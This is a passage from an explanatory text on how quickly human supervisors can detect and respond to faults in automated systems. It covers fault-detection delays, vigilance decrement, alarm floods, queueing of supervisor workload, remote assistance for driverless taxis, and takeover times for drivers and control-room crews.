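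In *Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems*, Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues (2026) measured the accuracy and delay of three machine-learning detectors on 9,022 simulated faults in a 90-kilovolt power line. Each detector examined 20 milliseconds of voltage and current at a time and made a new decision every 2.5 milliseconds. To compare them fairly, Oelhaf and colleagues set each detector's threshold to allow about one false alarm per 1,000 decisions.

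Their general measure of accuracy was AUC, the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a random faulty sample than to a random normal one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | AUC | Decisions missed during an established fault | Median delay | Delay exceeded by 5% of detected faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted decision trees | 0.99999 | 0.007% | 1.3 ms | 2.4 ms |
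| Convolutional neural network | 0.99970 | 0.008% | 1.5 ms | 3.0 ms |
| Logistic regression | 0.99931 | 1.99% | 1.8 ms | 14.0 ms |

The three models have almost identical AUCs, but logistic regression missed about 280 times as many decisions as the decision trees, and its slowest detections took almost six times as long. Little of this difference appears in the median delays, so an analyst who wants to know whether a cue will arrive in time needs to look at the slowest detections as well as the median.

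These delays exclude the time to filter the measurements, send the signal and open a circuit breaker. No human could respond within milliseconds. The data also contained no disturbances other than faults. Other disturbances, such as the switching of healthy equipment, might have caused more false alarms. Even without them, between 11 and 17 per cent of the simulated episodes contained at least one false alarm after the fault had cleared. Only 0.12 to 0.16 per cent of the decisions in that period were wrong, but each episode contained hundreds of decisions.

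A more accurate detector can even take longer to raise an alarm. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tested detectors on software agents that learn by trial and error in simulations. In tests where the agent's observations arrived late, the detector with the best AUC, 0.697, took an average of 323 steps to raise an alarm in episodes only 334 steps long. Its alarm threshold was its highest score in a set of normal runs, and most abnormal scores stayed below that until late in the episode. Another detector took only 73 steps, but its AUC of 0.533 was close to guessing, so its early alarms may be largely due to chance.

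Simulation results also may not hold in a real plant. For one type of disturbance, the best of the traditional statistical detectors that Blakely tested flagged every disturbed sample in a simulated chemical process but only 6 per cent in data from a real sodium test loop. Other differences between the two processes may explain part of the drop. Blakely measured the share of samples flagged, not the delay, but a detector that flags few samples is likely to take longer to raise its first alarm.

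*What Streaming Anomaly Detection Finds (and Misses) in Industrial Time Series* (Parrino, Ajenjo and colleagues, 2026) tests 29 detectors on 25 years of hourly data from a French nuclear site. River debris can clog the site's cooling-water filters and force a reactor to shut down. Most detectors found the obvious clusters of clogging events but rarely found isolated events. Many also flagged planned shutdowns, which were unusual but harmless.

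Another of the shared false alarms came in March 2007, when a high river flow and a spring tide created ideal conditions for clogging. Parrino and colleagues suggest that the staff may have acted early enough to prevent a shutdown. If so, the scoring counted a useful cue as an error because the staff had prevented the shutdown. EDF, which runs the site, has not yet put any of the detectors into operation.

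### When automatic control hides the fault

A controller that compensates for a fault also hides it, an effect Bainbridge described as "camouflage". An alarm on the controlled variable therefore stays silent until the controller reaches its limit.

A reactor's controller might regulate the temperature with a cooling valve that is normally half open. If deposits clog the cooler so that it loses 1 per cent of its original capacity every minute, the controller compensates by opening the valve further, and the temperature stays normal. If the cooling is proportional to the valve opening, the valve is three-quarters open after 33 minutes and fully open after 50.

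Only then does the temperature begin to rise. Suppose the reactor produces heat at a constant rate, enough to raise its temperature by 10 °C a minute if there were no cooling. The temperature reaches an alarm set at 10 °C above normal after another 10 minutes, an hour after the fault began. If the reactor ruptures at 80 °C above normal, the detection delay takes up 60 of the 78 minutes between the fault and the rupture, which leaves the operator 18 minutes.

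The operator also takes over in worse conditions than the controller faced at the start. The temperature is already rising by 2 °C a minute and the valve can't open any further, so the operator has to find another source of cooling or reduce the heat that the reactor produces.

An alarm on the valve itself, set at three-quarters open, would have sounded 27 minutes earlier, while the controller still had some cooling in reserve. It would also cause false alarms, because the valve opens further whenever the plant raises production or the cooling water is warm. Engineers can avoid some of these by comparing the valve's position with the position expected for the current load.

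The US National Transportation Safety Board found that an autopilot had similarly hidden a developing problem in an accident on 19 February 1985. A China Airlines Boeing 747 was cruising at 41,000 feet over the Pacific when its outer right engine lost thrust. The crew noticed and tried to restore power, but left the autopilot on. The left engines pushed harder than the right ones, which tended to turn and roll the aircraft to the right. A pilot would normally counter this with the rudder, but the autopilot could use only the ailerons and spoilers on the wings.

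The autopilot kept the wings level by turning the control wheel further and further to the left as the falling speed made the ailerons less effective. Once the wheel reached the autopilot's limit of about 23 degrees, the aircraft began to roll to the right. The captain, who was concentrating on the speed, disconnected the autopilot so that he could lower the nose, but he didn't apply the rudder. The aircraft rolled over and dived into cloud, where the crew lost sight of the horizon and didn't believe their instruments.

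The 747 fell more than 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes. The captain regained control only after the aircraft came out of the cloud at about 11,000 feet, and he levelled off at about 9,500 feet. Two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured. The Board attributed the accident to the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the flight instruments, and named his over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. The crew had received a prompt cue about the engine, but the only early sign that the autopilot was nearing the limit of its control authority was the angle of the control wheel.

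## Anomaly frequency and the monitoring it demands

The 747's crew could see the angle of the control wheel, but it was useful as a warning only if one of them looked at it and understood what it meant. People who monitor for rare events tend to miss them or react slowly. When anomalies are frequent, supervisors stay in practice, but they may have to finish dealing with one before they can respond to the next.

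### Watching for rare events

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force noticed that its radar operators became less efficient over a shift. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in a laboratory. *Performance-linked visual feedback slows response times during a sustained attention task* describes his test, in which participants watched a clock hand move in small, equal steps for two hours and responded whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. Their attention began to decline after about 30 minutes.

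Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of research on it. As a watch goes on, people miss more targets and respond more slowly to the ones they notice. In Mackworth's experiments, a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline, but urging participants to be especially attentive had no effect.

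A long task can also tire people however often targets appear. Karimi-Rouzbahani, Woolgar and Rich (2021), in *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur*, separated this effect from that of rare targets by using the same task with frequent and with rare targets. Dots moved along marked paths towards an object in the middle of a screen, and most turned aside before reaching it. If a dot failed to turn, the participant had to press a button before it hit the object. Participants spent about 30 minutes on each version, in 110-second blocks that each contained 32 dots of the colour they had to watch.

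| | Frequent targets (16 of 32 dots) | Rare targets (2 of 32 dots) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed in the first block | 29% | 40% |
| Missed later on | about 17%, from roughly the fifth block | 76% in the last block |
| Change in response time | faster | slower |

Participants improved with practice when targets were frequent and got worse when they were rare. The 76 per cent figure is imprecise because each participant saw only two targets in that block, but the difference between the two versions was clear from the fourth block onwards.

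These percentages don't carry over directly to a control room. The "rare" targets still appeared about once a minute, while a plant operator may wait months for a serious anomaly, which should make the operator's task harder. But participants had only a brief moment to respond to each dot, whereas an operator who misses a high tank level can still notice it at the next look if it stays high.

Researchers disagree about what causes the decrement. Klein and Feltmate describe three possibilities: observers become worse at telling targets from other events, become more reluctant to report a doubtful target, or stop paying attention for a while. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) supports the last explanation. In the experiment, 60 people looked for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays of 16 letters each. The T appeared in 10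 per cent of the displays for 27 participants and in 50 per cent for the other 33. After a quarter of the displays, participants said whether they had been thinking about the search or about something else.

The group with rare targets missed a larger share of them and decided more quickly that a display contained no T. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the difference in misses. Dewis and colleagues relied on participants' reports of their own thoughts and didn't control how much their minds wandered, so the result is weaker evidence that mind wandering caused the extra misses than an experiment that controlled it would provide.

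*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained observers may miss 40 per cent or more of targets that appear in a tenth of displays or fewer. It also describes seven attempts to help searchers, including having two people search together. The only one that improved detection mixed in short periods with frequent targets and feedback, but it also increased false alarms.

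Practice with common anomalies may not prepare a supervisor for rare ones. In an experiment in *How did I miss that?*, people searched for specific targets and for targets that belonged to a broad category. When the broad category made up a fifth of the targets, people missed 37.5 per cent of the broad-category targets and 5 per cent of the specific ones. When the two kinds were equally common, they missed about 23 per cent of the broad-category targets. A supervisor also cannot rely on danger to attract attention. Song and Wolfe (2024) found in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* that drivers watching road videos missed rare hazards even when other drivers had rated them as very dangerous.

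### When most alarms are false

An alarm saves the supervisor from having to watch all the time, but if anomalies are rare, most alarms may be false. Suppose a process has one real anomaly per 1,000 hours, its alarm detects every anomaly, and it also sounds falsely once per 100 hours. In 1,000 hours the operator hears 1 real alarm and 10 false ones, so the share of alarms that are real is

1 ÷ (1 + 10) = 9 per cent.

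If engineers use a stricter threshold to reduce false alarms to one per 1,000 hours, half of all alarms are real, but the detection delay is longer. If they instead make the process ten times more reliable and leave the alarm unchanged, the plant is safer, but the operator hears 100 false alarms for every real one.

An operator who knows that ten alarms in eleven are false has good reason to check before acting. If each check takes 2 minutes, checking takes only 22 minutes in 1,000 hours. But when the anomaly is real, the check delays the response by 2 minutes, which is more than a quarter of the 7 minutes 18 seconds available for the pressure vessel in the previous section. Shutting down the plant at every alarm would avoid this delay but cause ten needless shutdowns for each useful one.

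Experiments on driving suggest that doubt can greatly slow people's responses. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports two experiments in which people responded to hazards in road scenes. When every trial contained a hazard and the warning came as the hazard appeared, the average response took 0.28 seconds. When only half the trials contained a hazard, responses to hazards with a correct warning took 1.67 seconds. At 30 metres per second, a car travels another 42 metres in the extra time.

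Other differences between the two experiments may have contributed. A response in 0.28 seconds is also so fast that participants may have reacted to the sound without looking for the hazard, which would make sense only if the warning was always right.

Every day, network security analysts have to investigate a stream of automatic alerts one by one, and *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* notes that most of the alerts are false.

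### How often somebody has to look

Without an alarm, a supervisor has to check the process regularly. If the checks are *T* minutes apart and an anomaly is equally likely to begin at any moment, the average detection delay is *T* ÷ 2 minutes and the longest is *T* minutes.

To be in time even in the worst case, the supervisor must notice the anomaly at the next check and still complete the engagement before the latest effective action. With that moment measured from the start of the anomaly, the condition is

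*T* < latest effective action − engagement time.

For the overflowing tank in the first section, the drain must be open within 20 minutes of the valve sticking, and the operator needs 12 minutes to open it. Without an alarm, the checks must therefore be less than 8 minutes apart. This assumes the operator can see the problem as soon as the valve sticks. If the level looks normal for the first 3 minutes, the limit falls to 5 minutes.

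Planning for the average delay would be a mistake. With a check every 10 minutes, the delay exceeds 8 minutes in one case out of five, and the tank overflows each time. The average delay is only 5 minutes, which would let the operator open the drain in time, at minute 17. With a check every 20 minutes, the operator is too late 60 per cent of the time.

Irregular checks make the average detection delay longer. Suppose an operator checks six times an hour, but the gaps alternate between 2 and 18 minutes. An anomaly has a 90 per cent chance of beginning in a long gap, where the average wait is 9 minutes, and a 10 per cent chance of beginning in a short one, where it is 1 minute. The overall average is 8.2 minutes, compared with 5 minutes if the checks were evenly spaced 10 minutes apart.

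The supervisor may also look and fail to notice. If each check has a 40 per cent chance of missing the problem, a single check before the deadline isn't enough. Checking every 2 minutes gives the tank's operator four chances in 8 minutes, and the probability of missing all four is 0.4⁴, or about 2.6 per cent. This assumes the misses are independent, but an operator whose mind is wandering may well miss several checks in a row. More frequent checks also make each one less likely to find anything. With one anomaly per 1,000 hours, checking every 2 minutes means 30,000 checks per anomaly, so the anomaly is far rarer than the targets in the search experiments.

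Periodic checks therefore suit slow processes. The driver in the earlier example, 5 seconds from a barrier on a dry road, must start braking within 3.1 seconds. If the driver needs 1.5 seconds to react after seeing the barrier, glances at the road must be less than 1.6 seconds apart, which leaves hardly any time for anything else.

Checks also take time. If inspecting a tank takes 30 seconds and each tank needs an inspection every 8 minutes, one operator can cover at most 16 tanks, and covering all 16 leaves no time to open a drain.

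### Alarm floods

When anomalies are frequent, the limit is how many the supervisor can handle. One fault can set off many alarms. For example, a stopped pump may trigger alarms for low flow, low pressure and high temperature, followed by more from the equipment downstream. When alarms arrive faster than the supervisor can deal with them, engineers call it an alarm flood.

Older control rooms had fewer alarms because each one needed wiring and a place on a crowded panel. Once computers replaced the panels, adding an alarm cost almost nothing, and some installers routinely set alarms at 20 and 80 per cent of every instrument's range.

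ISA-18.2, an American standard for managing alarms in process plants, sets targets for the number of alarms an operator receives, and the international standard IEC 62682 is based on it. Under ISA-18.2, an average of about 6 alarms an hour is likely to be acceptable, and about 12 is the most an operator can manage. More than 10 alarms in 10 minutes count as a flood, which should happen in fewer than 1 per cent of 10-minute periods, or about ten periods a week.

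The standard needs a separate target for alarm floods because a daily average can fail to show them. A plant with 144 alarms in a day averages 6 an hour and meets the target. But if 100 of those alarms arrive within 10 minutes, the operator has 6 seconds for each, probably during the most dangerous part of the day.

### Waiting for a busy supervisor

A supervisor can fall behind without a flood. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, starts from the share of time the supervisor is busy:

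busy share = anomaly rate × handling time.

The handling time is the engagement time plus the full stabilisation time. If an anomaly takes 5 minutes to handle and there are 6 an hour, the supervisor is busy for 30 minutes of every hour, or 50 per cent of the time.

If anomalies arrive at random and the handling times vary widely (following an exponential distribution), the average wait before the supervisor can start is

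average wait = handling time × busy share ÷ (1 − busy share).

| Anomalies per hour | Busy share | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 5 minutes |
| 9 | 75% | 15 minutes |
| 10.8 | 90% | 45 minutes |
| 11.4 | 95% | 95 minutes |

The wait rises steeply because a supervisor with little free time has few chances to catch up after several anomalies arrive close together. At 12 anomalies an hour, the supervisor is busy 100 per cent of the time and the backlog keeps growing. If every anomaly took exactly 5 minutes, the waits would be half as long but would rise in the same proportion.

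In this model, if a supervisor is busy half the time, which a manager might regard as underuse, 24 per cent of anomalies would wait more than 7 minutes 18 seconds before the supervisor began work on them. That is the entire time available for the pressure vessel. Handling the most urgent anomaly first would help, provided the supervisor can tell which one it is.

Sharing the work helps much more. If ten supervisors take anomalies from a single queue and each is busy 90 per cent of the time, the average wait falls from 45 minutes to 3.3, because all ten are unlikely to stay busy for long. But each supervisor must be able to handle any anomaly, which is difficult if each process takes time to learn.

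### How many machines one person can supervise

Robot researchers ask the same question in terms of the number of robots one person can control, which they call "fan-out". Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a simple formula. The *neglect time* is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and the *interaction time* is how long the human then has to spend on it:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time.

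A robot that works alone for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention takes up a tenth of its operator's time, so one operator can handle at most ten such robots, a fan-out of 10. *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)* (Damacharla, Javaid and colleagues, 2020) expresses fan-out as the inverse of "robot attention demand", the fraction of the task time that the human spends on interaction.

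The formula works only if each robot needs attention just as the operator finishes with the previous one. If robots need help at random moments, some must wait. In a standard queueing model with the same average times, ten robots would each wait an average of about 2 minutes for the operator, who would still be idle 17 per cent of the time. With five robots, the average wait would be about half a minute. Fan-out is therefore an upper limit, and the safe number is lower if the robots can't wait.

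The formula also leaves out the time the operator needs to work out what a robot has been doing. If that takes an extra minute each time, the interaction time doubles and the fan-out falls from 10 to 5.5. *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2019) describes how operators of many robots can lose engagement and awareness of the task. It notes that one person can typically keep track of only seven things at once, give or take two.

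Olsen and Wood found in tests that the benefit of adding simulated robots levelled off at about eight, according to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014). They thought the number depended heavily on the task. The 2014 paper itself found some tasks with no such plateau.

The drawbacks of sharing an operator can also be small. *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019) compared one person guiding robots one at a time with one person guiding four at once as the robots reached for objects on cluttered shelves. For 20 tasks with a limit of 5 minutes each, guiding four at once cut the longest possible working time from 100 minutes to 25. The robots took slightly longer to plan their movements and succeeded less often. The system waited an average of 15 seconds for human input, which is safe for a robot in front of a shelf but not for a car approaching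 a barrier.

Supervisors in the field may have more to do than the designers intended. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes robots built for an underground exploration contest that allowed one human supervisor per team. The designers planned for very little human involvement, but at the first event the supervisor found that robots sometimes reported the wrong type or location of an object. The designers later added manual controls, and the supervisor's workload increased substantially as the fleet grew.

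### Remote assistants for driverless vehicles

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for its fleet of 3,000 driverless taxis in February 2026. That is about 43 vehicles per assistant, but the fleet includes vehicles that are parked or charging. The fleet drives over 4 million miles a week, or about 340 miles for each hour that an assistant is on duty. If we assume the cars average 15 miles an hour on the road, about 23 of them are moving at any time for each assistant. Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, according to the website Human Progress, but have since relaxed the rule.

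The ratio alone doesn't show how busy the assistants are. Waymo's 400,000 trips a week come to about 34 per assistant-hour. If each trip produced one 30-second request, assistants would be busy 28 per cent of the time, and three such requests per trip would raise that to 85 per cent. The true rate isn't public. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey, states that he asked seven companies how often their remote staff intervene and all seven refused to answer.

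The companies did explain what these employees can do. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, told the senator that its specialists can give a truck information or advice but can't steer, brake or accelerate. Waymo's assistants can suggest a path around an obstacle, which the car's software may reject. A specialist team at Waymo can also prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, though by February 2026 the company had used this function only in training. Tesla's operators have wider powers, according to its reply, and can change a car's path or, as a last resort, drive it themselves at up to 10 miles an hour.

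None of this is fast enough to prevent an imminent collision. According to Waymo's letter to the senator, an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and the car's software remains responsible for avoiding collisions. The network causes little of the delay, because the median one-way transmission time is about 150 milliseconds to Waymo's American centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad.

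Waymo's remote assistants wait in a shared pool and answer requests from individual cars, rather than watching the cars continuously. This avoids the long, uneventful watches that cause people to miss rare targets. But if the software doesn't detect a problem, the car sends no request, and the assistants don't regularly check for problems it has missed. Assistants can also respond to a request incorrectly. The senator's office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus whose stop sign was extended, after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information.

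A shared pool works well when requests are independent, but a single event can affect the whole fleet. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a human to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a "concentrated spike" of requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

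The delays also affected emergency services. At a later city hearing reported by SFCTA, the county transportation authority, officials said at least three Waymo vehicles had obstructed emergency crews, delaying one ambulance by 40 minutes. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software didn't appear to have failed and called the problem an "operational management failure".

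The formula for the average wait doesn't apply to such a surge, and the effects can last long after the surge ends. Suppose ten assistants can together handle 120 requests an hour. If 240 an hour arrive for half an hour, 60 are left waiting at the end, and the last of them waits another 30 minutes. Even if the rate then falls to 60 an hour, half of what the team can handle, the backlog takes an hour to clear.

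The calculation also treats each request as a separate job. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, pointed out that some of the stranded cars were blocking one another, so an assistant might have to move one before another could leave. Answering requests in order of arrival could then waste time on cars that were still blocked.

Hiring enough staff for the worst hour of the year would leave most of them idle the rest of the time. Companies can also reduce the number of requests. Zoox, another driverless taxi company, monitors how busy its remote staff are and takes vehicles out of service if necessary. During the blackout, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves, as Smart Cities Dive reported. It later began updating the fleet's software to give the cars more information about regional power cuts.

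## Engagement time: from the cue to the first effective action

A driverless taxi's request for help can wait in a queue for minutes before an assistant looks at it, and that wait is part of the engagement time. Even a supervisor with nothing else to do needs time to respond. Drivers usually need a few seconds, while control-room crews may need many minutes.

### The stages of an engagement

Analysts often have few measured times for an action, so Xing and colleagues list what operators do at each stage and what can slow them down. The table condenses their lists.

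| Stage | What takes time | What lengthens it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the current task | Breaking off to respond | Interference from other work |
| Noticing and confirming | Seeing or hearing the cue, then checking it against other readings | No alarm, long gaps between checks, confirming readings in another place |
| Diagnosing | Collecting readings, resolving conflicts between them, waiting for a trend to become clear, finding the right place in the procedure | Badly organised displays, an unfamiliar fault, a heavy workload |
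| Deciding | Choosing a response | Conflicting goals, decision-makers in different places, a need for agreement |
| Reaching the controls | Walking to the equipment, fetching tools, putting on protective clothing | Locked doors, smoke, steam, radiation |
| Acting | Carrying out the steps and waiting for the system to respond | Complex actions, little practice, extreme heat or cold |

A conspicuous alarm shortens only the noticing stage, which may already take a few seconds. Suppose the operator of the pressure vessel needs 20 seconds to break off from another job, 40 seconds to confirm the alarm, 2 minutes to diagnose the fault, 1 minute to decide what to do, 90 seconds to walk to a valve and 30 seconds to open it. The total is 6 minutes, within the 7 minutes 18 seconds available.

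An interruption could use up the spare time. Xing and colleagues report that an interruption can lengthen a task by 30 to 100 per cent, depending on the task and not counting the interruption itself. If a 30-second phone call interrupts the operator's 3 minutes of diagnosis and decision, that work takes 3.9 to 6 minutes. With the call included, the engagement takes between 7 minutes 24 seconds and 9 minutes 30 seconds, so the operator is too late even at the lower end.

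People who estimate these times tend to imagine the task going well. Xing and colleagues therefore advise analysts to ask several operators or trainers how long the slowest crews would take, as well as the average. The estimate should include the time crews spend checking one another's work and completing procedure steps that don't contribute to the action. Crews can also get stuck in a procedure while they wait for a particular condition.

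Sometimes a crew doesn't notice the cue at all. Chang describes a training exercise in which 14 crews had to recognise that a cooling-water pump had stopped. One crew missed the alarm, even though the alarm panels were dark beforehand and the exercise's designers foresaw nothing that would make it hard to spot. In the NRC's training data, most crews that failed to detect a signal had no procedure step directing them to it.

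### Hands on the wheel and a correct decision

Most of the detailed timing evidence comes from driving simulators. The simulated car drives itself while the participant does something else, until a sound or message prompts them to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) lists several events at which researchers stop timing: when the driver's gaze first moves, when it reaches the road, when the hands reach the wheel, and when the driver intervenes. The interval from the prompt to the intervention is called the "takeover time".

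Researchers also disagree about what counts as an intervention. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) found two interpretations. Some researchers measure until the driver is physically ready to drive, for example with both hands back on the wheel. Others measure until the first deliberate input, which usually means turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10 per cent of the way down.

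Two studies in the review found that the time to physical readiness hardly varies between situations, perhaps because reaching for the wheel is largely a reflex. A measurement that ends at physical readiness will therefore miss most of the extra time a driver needs in a difficult situation. For this reason, Liang and colleagues measure up to the driver's first deliberate input.

Even a deliberate input may be wrong. If a driver swerves towards an occupied lane after 2 seconds, the experiment records a takeover time of 2 seconds, although the driver has done nothing to avoid the hazard. Zhang and colleagues also count a button press as an intervention. The takeover times in these studies are therefore a lower limit on engagement time, which ends only when the driver takes an effective action.

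### How long drivers take

Zhang and colleagues collected 520 mean or median takeover times from 129 studies, almost all of them in simulators. The average was 2.72 seconds, according to Liang and colleagues, but the individual means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Much of this variation comes from differences between the tasks. Drivers who had to brake at a bright red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average, while the slowest group had a 60-second countdown and no reason to hurry.

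To find out what affects takeover time, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within each study, looked for patterns across studies, and combined both approaches in a statistical model. All three methods linked shorter times to:

- a more urgent situation;
- not holding a device or doing a visual task;
- having already experienced a takeover in the same experiment;
- a request that included sound or vibration.

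Age had no consistent effect.

In one experiment from Liang and colleagues' review, young drivers with no other task responded in 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. A phone conversation in light traffic raised the time only to 2.76 seconds. Traffic probably had the larger effect because drivers had to find a gap before changing lanes, which lengthens the decision. A better cue can save time at an earlier stage. In another experiment, drivers who were watching a video responded in 2.42 seconds to a visual message and in 1.88 seconds to a visual message with vibration.

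Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied routine handovers, whereas earlier researchers had mostly studied emergencies. They tested 26 people aged 20 to 52 in a simulator at 70 miles an hour, with and without a secondary task. Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety* reports that the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. At that speed, a car travels about 60 metres in 1.9 seconds and about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. The secondary task made responses slower and more variable.

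The slowest of these drivers might well have responded sooner in an emergency. But Stanton argued in The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars* that designers should accommodate "the full range of response times", because they can't assume every driver will respond as quickly as the average.

Takeovers in real cars may be faster. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 cases from four manufacturers, averaging 1.14 seconds. But the drivers were probably testing the cars and watching the road, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly someone who is reading or watching a film would take over.

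### Why drivers respond faster when they have less time

In driving research, the "time budget" is the time between the takeover request and when the car reaches the hazard or the limit of what its software can handle. Drivers tend to take longer when the time budget is longer. The table shows five experiments from Liang and colleagues' review. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

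| Speed of the car | Time budget | Mean takeover time | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 km/h | 5 s | 2.10 s | 2.90 s |
| | 7 s | 2.89 s | 4.11 s |
| 110 km/h | 4 s | 2.28 s | 1.72 s |
| | 8 s | 2.80 s | 5.20 s |
| 97 km/h | 4 s | 1.75 s | 2.25 s |
| | 7 s | 1.79 s | 5.21 s |
| 64 km/h | 5 s | 2.05 s | 2.95 s |
| | 8 s | 2.45 s | 5.55 s |
| | 10 s | 2.60 s | 7.40 s |
| 60 km/h | 3 s | 2.07 s | 0.93 s |
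| | 7 s | 2.98 s | 4.02 s |
| | 11 s | 3.47 s | 7.53 s |
| | 15 s | 3.08 s | 11.92 s |

According to Zhang and colleagues, an earlier review of 25 studies by Eriksson and Stanton also found that mean takeover times rose with the time budget, from 1.14 seconds with a 3-second budget to 3.04 seconds with a 7-second one.

A driver who sees a hazard close ahead has to act at once, while one with more time can finish a sentence, look in the mirrors and choose a gap. The measured takeover time therefore depends both on what the driver can do and on how much they feel the need to hurry. Zhang and colleagues call for research that separates the two. Until then, times from emergency experiments may be too short for planning routine handovers, and Eriksson and Stanton also warned against using them that way.

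But drivers use only part of the extra time before responding. In the experiment at 60 km/h, raising the budget from 3 to 7 seconds delayed the average response by 0.9 seconds and left drivers 3.1 more seconds after responding. A longer budget does not always delay the response. At 97 km/h the response time was almost the same with both budgets, and at 60 km/h drivers responded slightly sooner with 15 seconds than with 11.

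When the time budget is short, drivers shorten their checks and decisions and tend to overreact. Liang and colleagues conclude that very short budgets produce fast responses but poor driving. They suggest that very long budgets can also do harm, because drivers may mistake an early request for a false alarm. They combine the two effects in a curve that rises to a best time budget and then slowly falls. They offer the curve as a hypothesis for other researchers to test and give no figures for it.

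In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) tested how much time drivers need after they respond to a takeover request. In a simulator, 57 people each completed nine takeovers. The car was travelling at 100 km/h and signalled the driver to take over 7 seconds before it would reach a crash that blocked its lane. Everyone avoided the crash, but drivers who had little time left after responding braked and steered harder. Results improved as the time left increased, up to about 5 or 6 seconds.

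This doesn't show that a few extra seconds would have made those drivers smoother. The budget was always 7 seconds, so only drivers who responded within about 2 seconds had 5 or 6 seconds left. The comparison is therefore between quick and slow responders, and the slow ones may have been less skilled or in heavier traffic. Short budgets produce quick but poor responses, whereas quick responses went with good driving here because no shorter deadline had forced them.

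### How long control-room crews take

Control-room crews follow procedures and consult colleagues, so their times are longer than drivers' and vary for different reasons. Chang summarises two analyses of how long nuclear crews took to complete actions, based on data from experiments by the Electric Power Research Institute and from a simulator laboratory at Halden in Norway.

In general, a lognormal distribution fitted the times best, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve and a few crews take much longer than the rest. Analysts often describe the spread by dividing the 95th percentile, the time within which 95 per cent of crews finish, by the median. In the institute's data this ratio reached six for some actions. For long actions, Chang considers two a reasonable upper bound.

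The spread between crews was greatest for control-room actions that took less than about 20 minutes. This is probably because a long action has many steps, so a crew that is slow at one can be quick at another. A short action may depend on a single insight, which one crew has immediately and another takes several minutes to reach. Chang describes the findings as preliminary.

The data also include crews that made mistakes, such as starting with the wrong procedure and switching to the right one later. The NRC's method excludes the delays from such mistakes from the time required and calculates the probability of a mistake separately. An analyst who uses the full data in that method may therefore count part of the risk twice. Engagement time should still include these delays, because the process continues while the crew follows the wrong procedure.

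Chang found little data on work outside the control room. An analyst can time the walk to a valve on an ordinary day, but that doesn't show how long the walk takes when there is smoke or a locked door in the way.

*A Comparison of Operator Response Times Predicted by the HCR Model* (1990) compared crews' response times in a full-scale simulator with those predicted by a model. The model's basic framework agreed with the data, but its predictions depended heavily on the type of behaviour the analyst thought the task required. The paper also questioned how the model estimates the median response time. Simulators may not reproduce how crews behave in a real plant.

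Some researchers now build estimates from much smaller tasks, such as checking a reading or selecting a control. *Use of Time Distributions to Predict Operator Procedure Performance* (Park, Boring and colleagues, 2024) reports times from students and professional operators working through procedures on simulators. Some of the times fitted a lognormal distribution, and others fitted different distributions. An analyst who assumes a lognormal for every step could misjudge how often a crew will be very slow, because that depends on the far end of the distribution.

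### Why the mean is a poor design value

If designers allow only the mean engagement time, a large share of people will act too late. The table shows this for two invented control-room actions, assuming lognormal times with the spreads that Chang reports.

| | Short action | Long action |
|---|---|---|
| Median time | 5 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 95th percentile ÷ median | 6 | 2 |
| Mean time | 9 minutes | 66 minutes |
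| 95th percentile | 30 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Crews slower than the mean | 29% | 42% |
| Crews slower than twice the mean | 12% | 3% |

For the short action, some very slow crews raise the mean well above the median, so only 29 per cent of crews are slower than the mean.

The last row applies a rule of thumb from Xing and colleagues, which lets analysts assume there is enough time for an action with a written procedure if the time available is at least twice the average crew's time (a time margin of 100 per cent). In this example, one crew in eight would still be too late for the short action with that margin. Their other test compares the time available with the time the slowest crews are likely to need. It is safer when crews differ widely, provided the analyst can estimate the slowest time.

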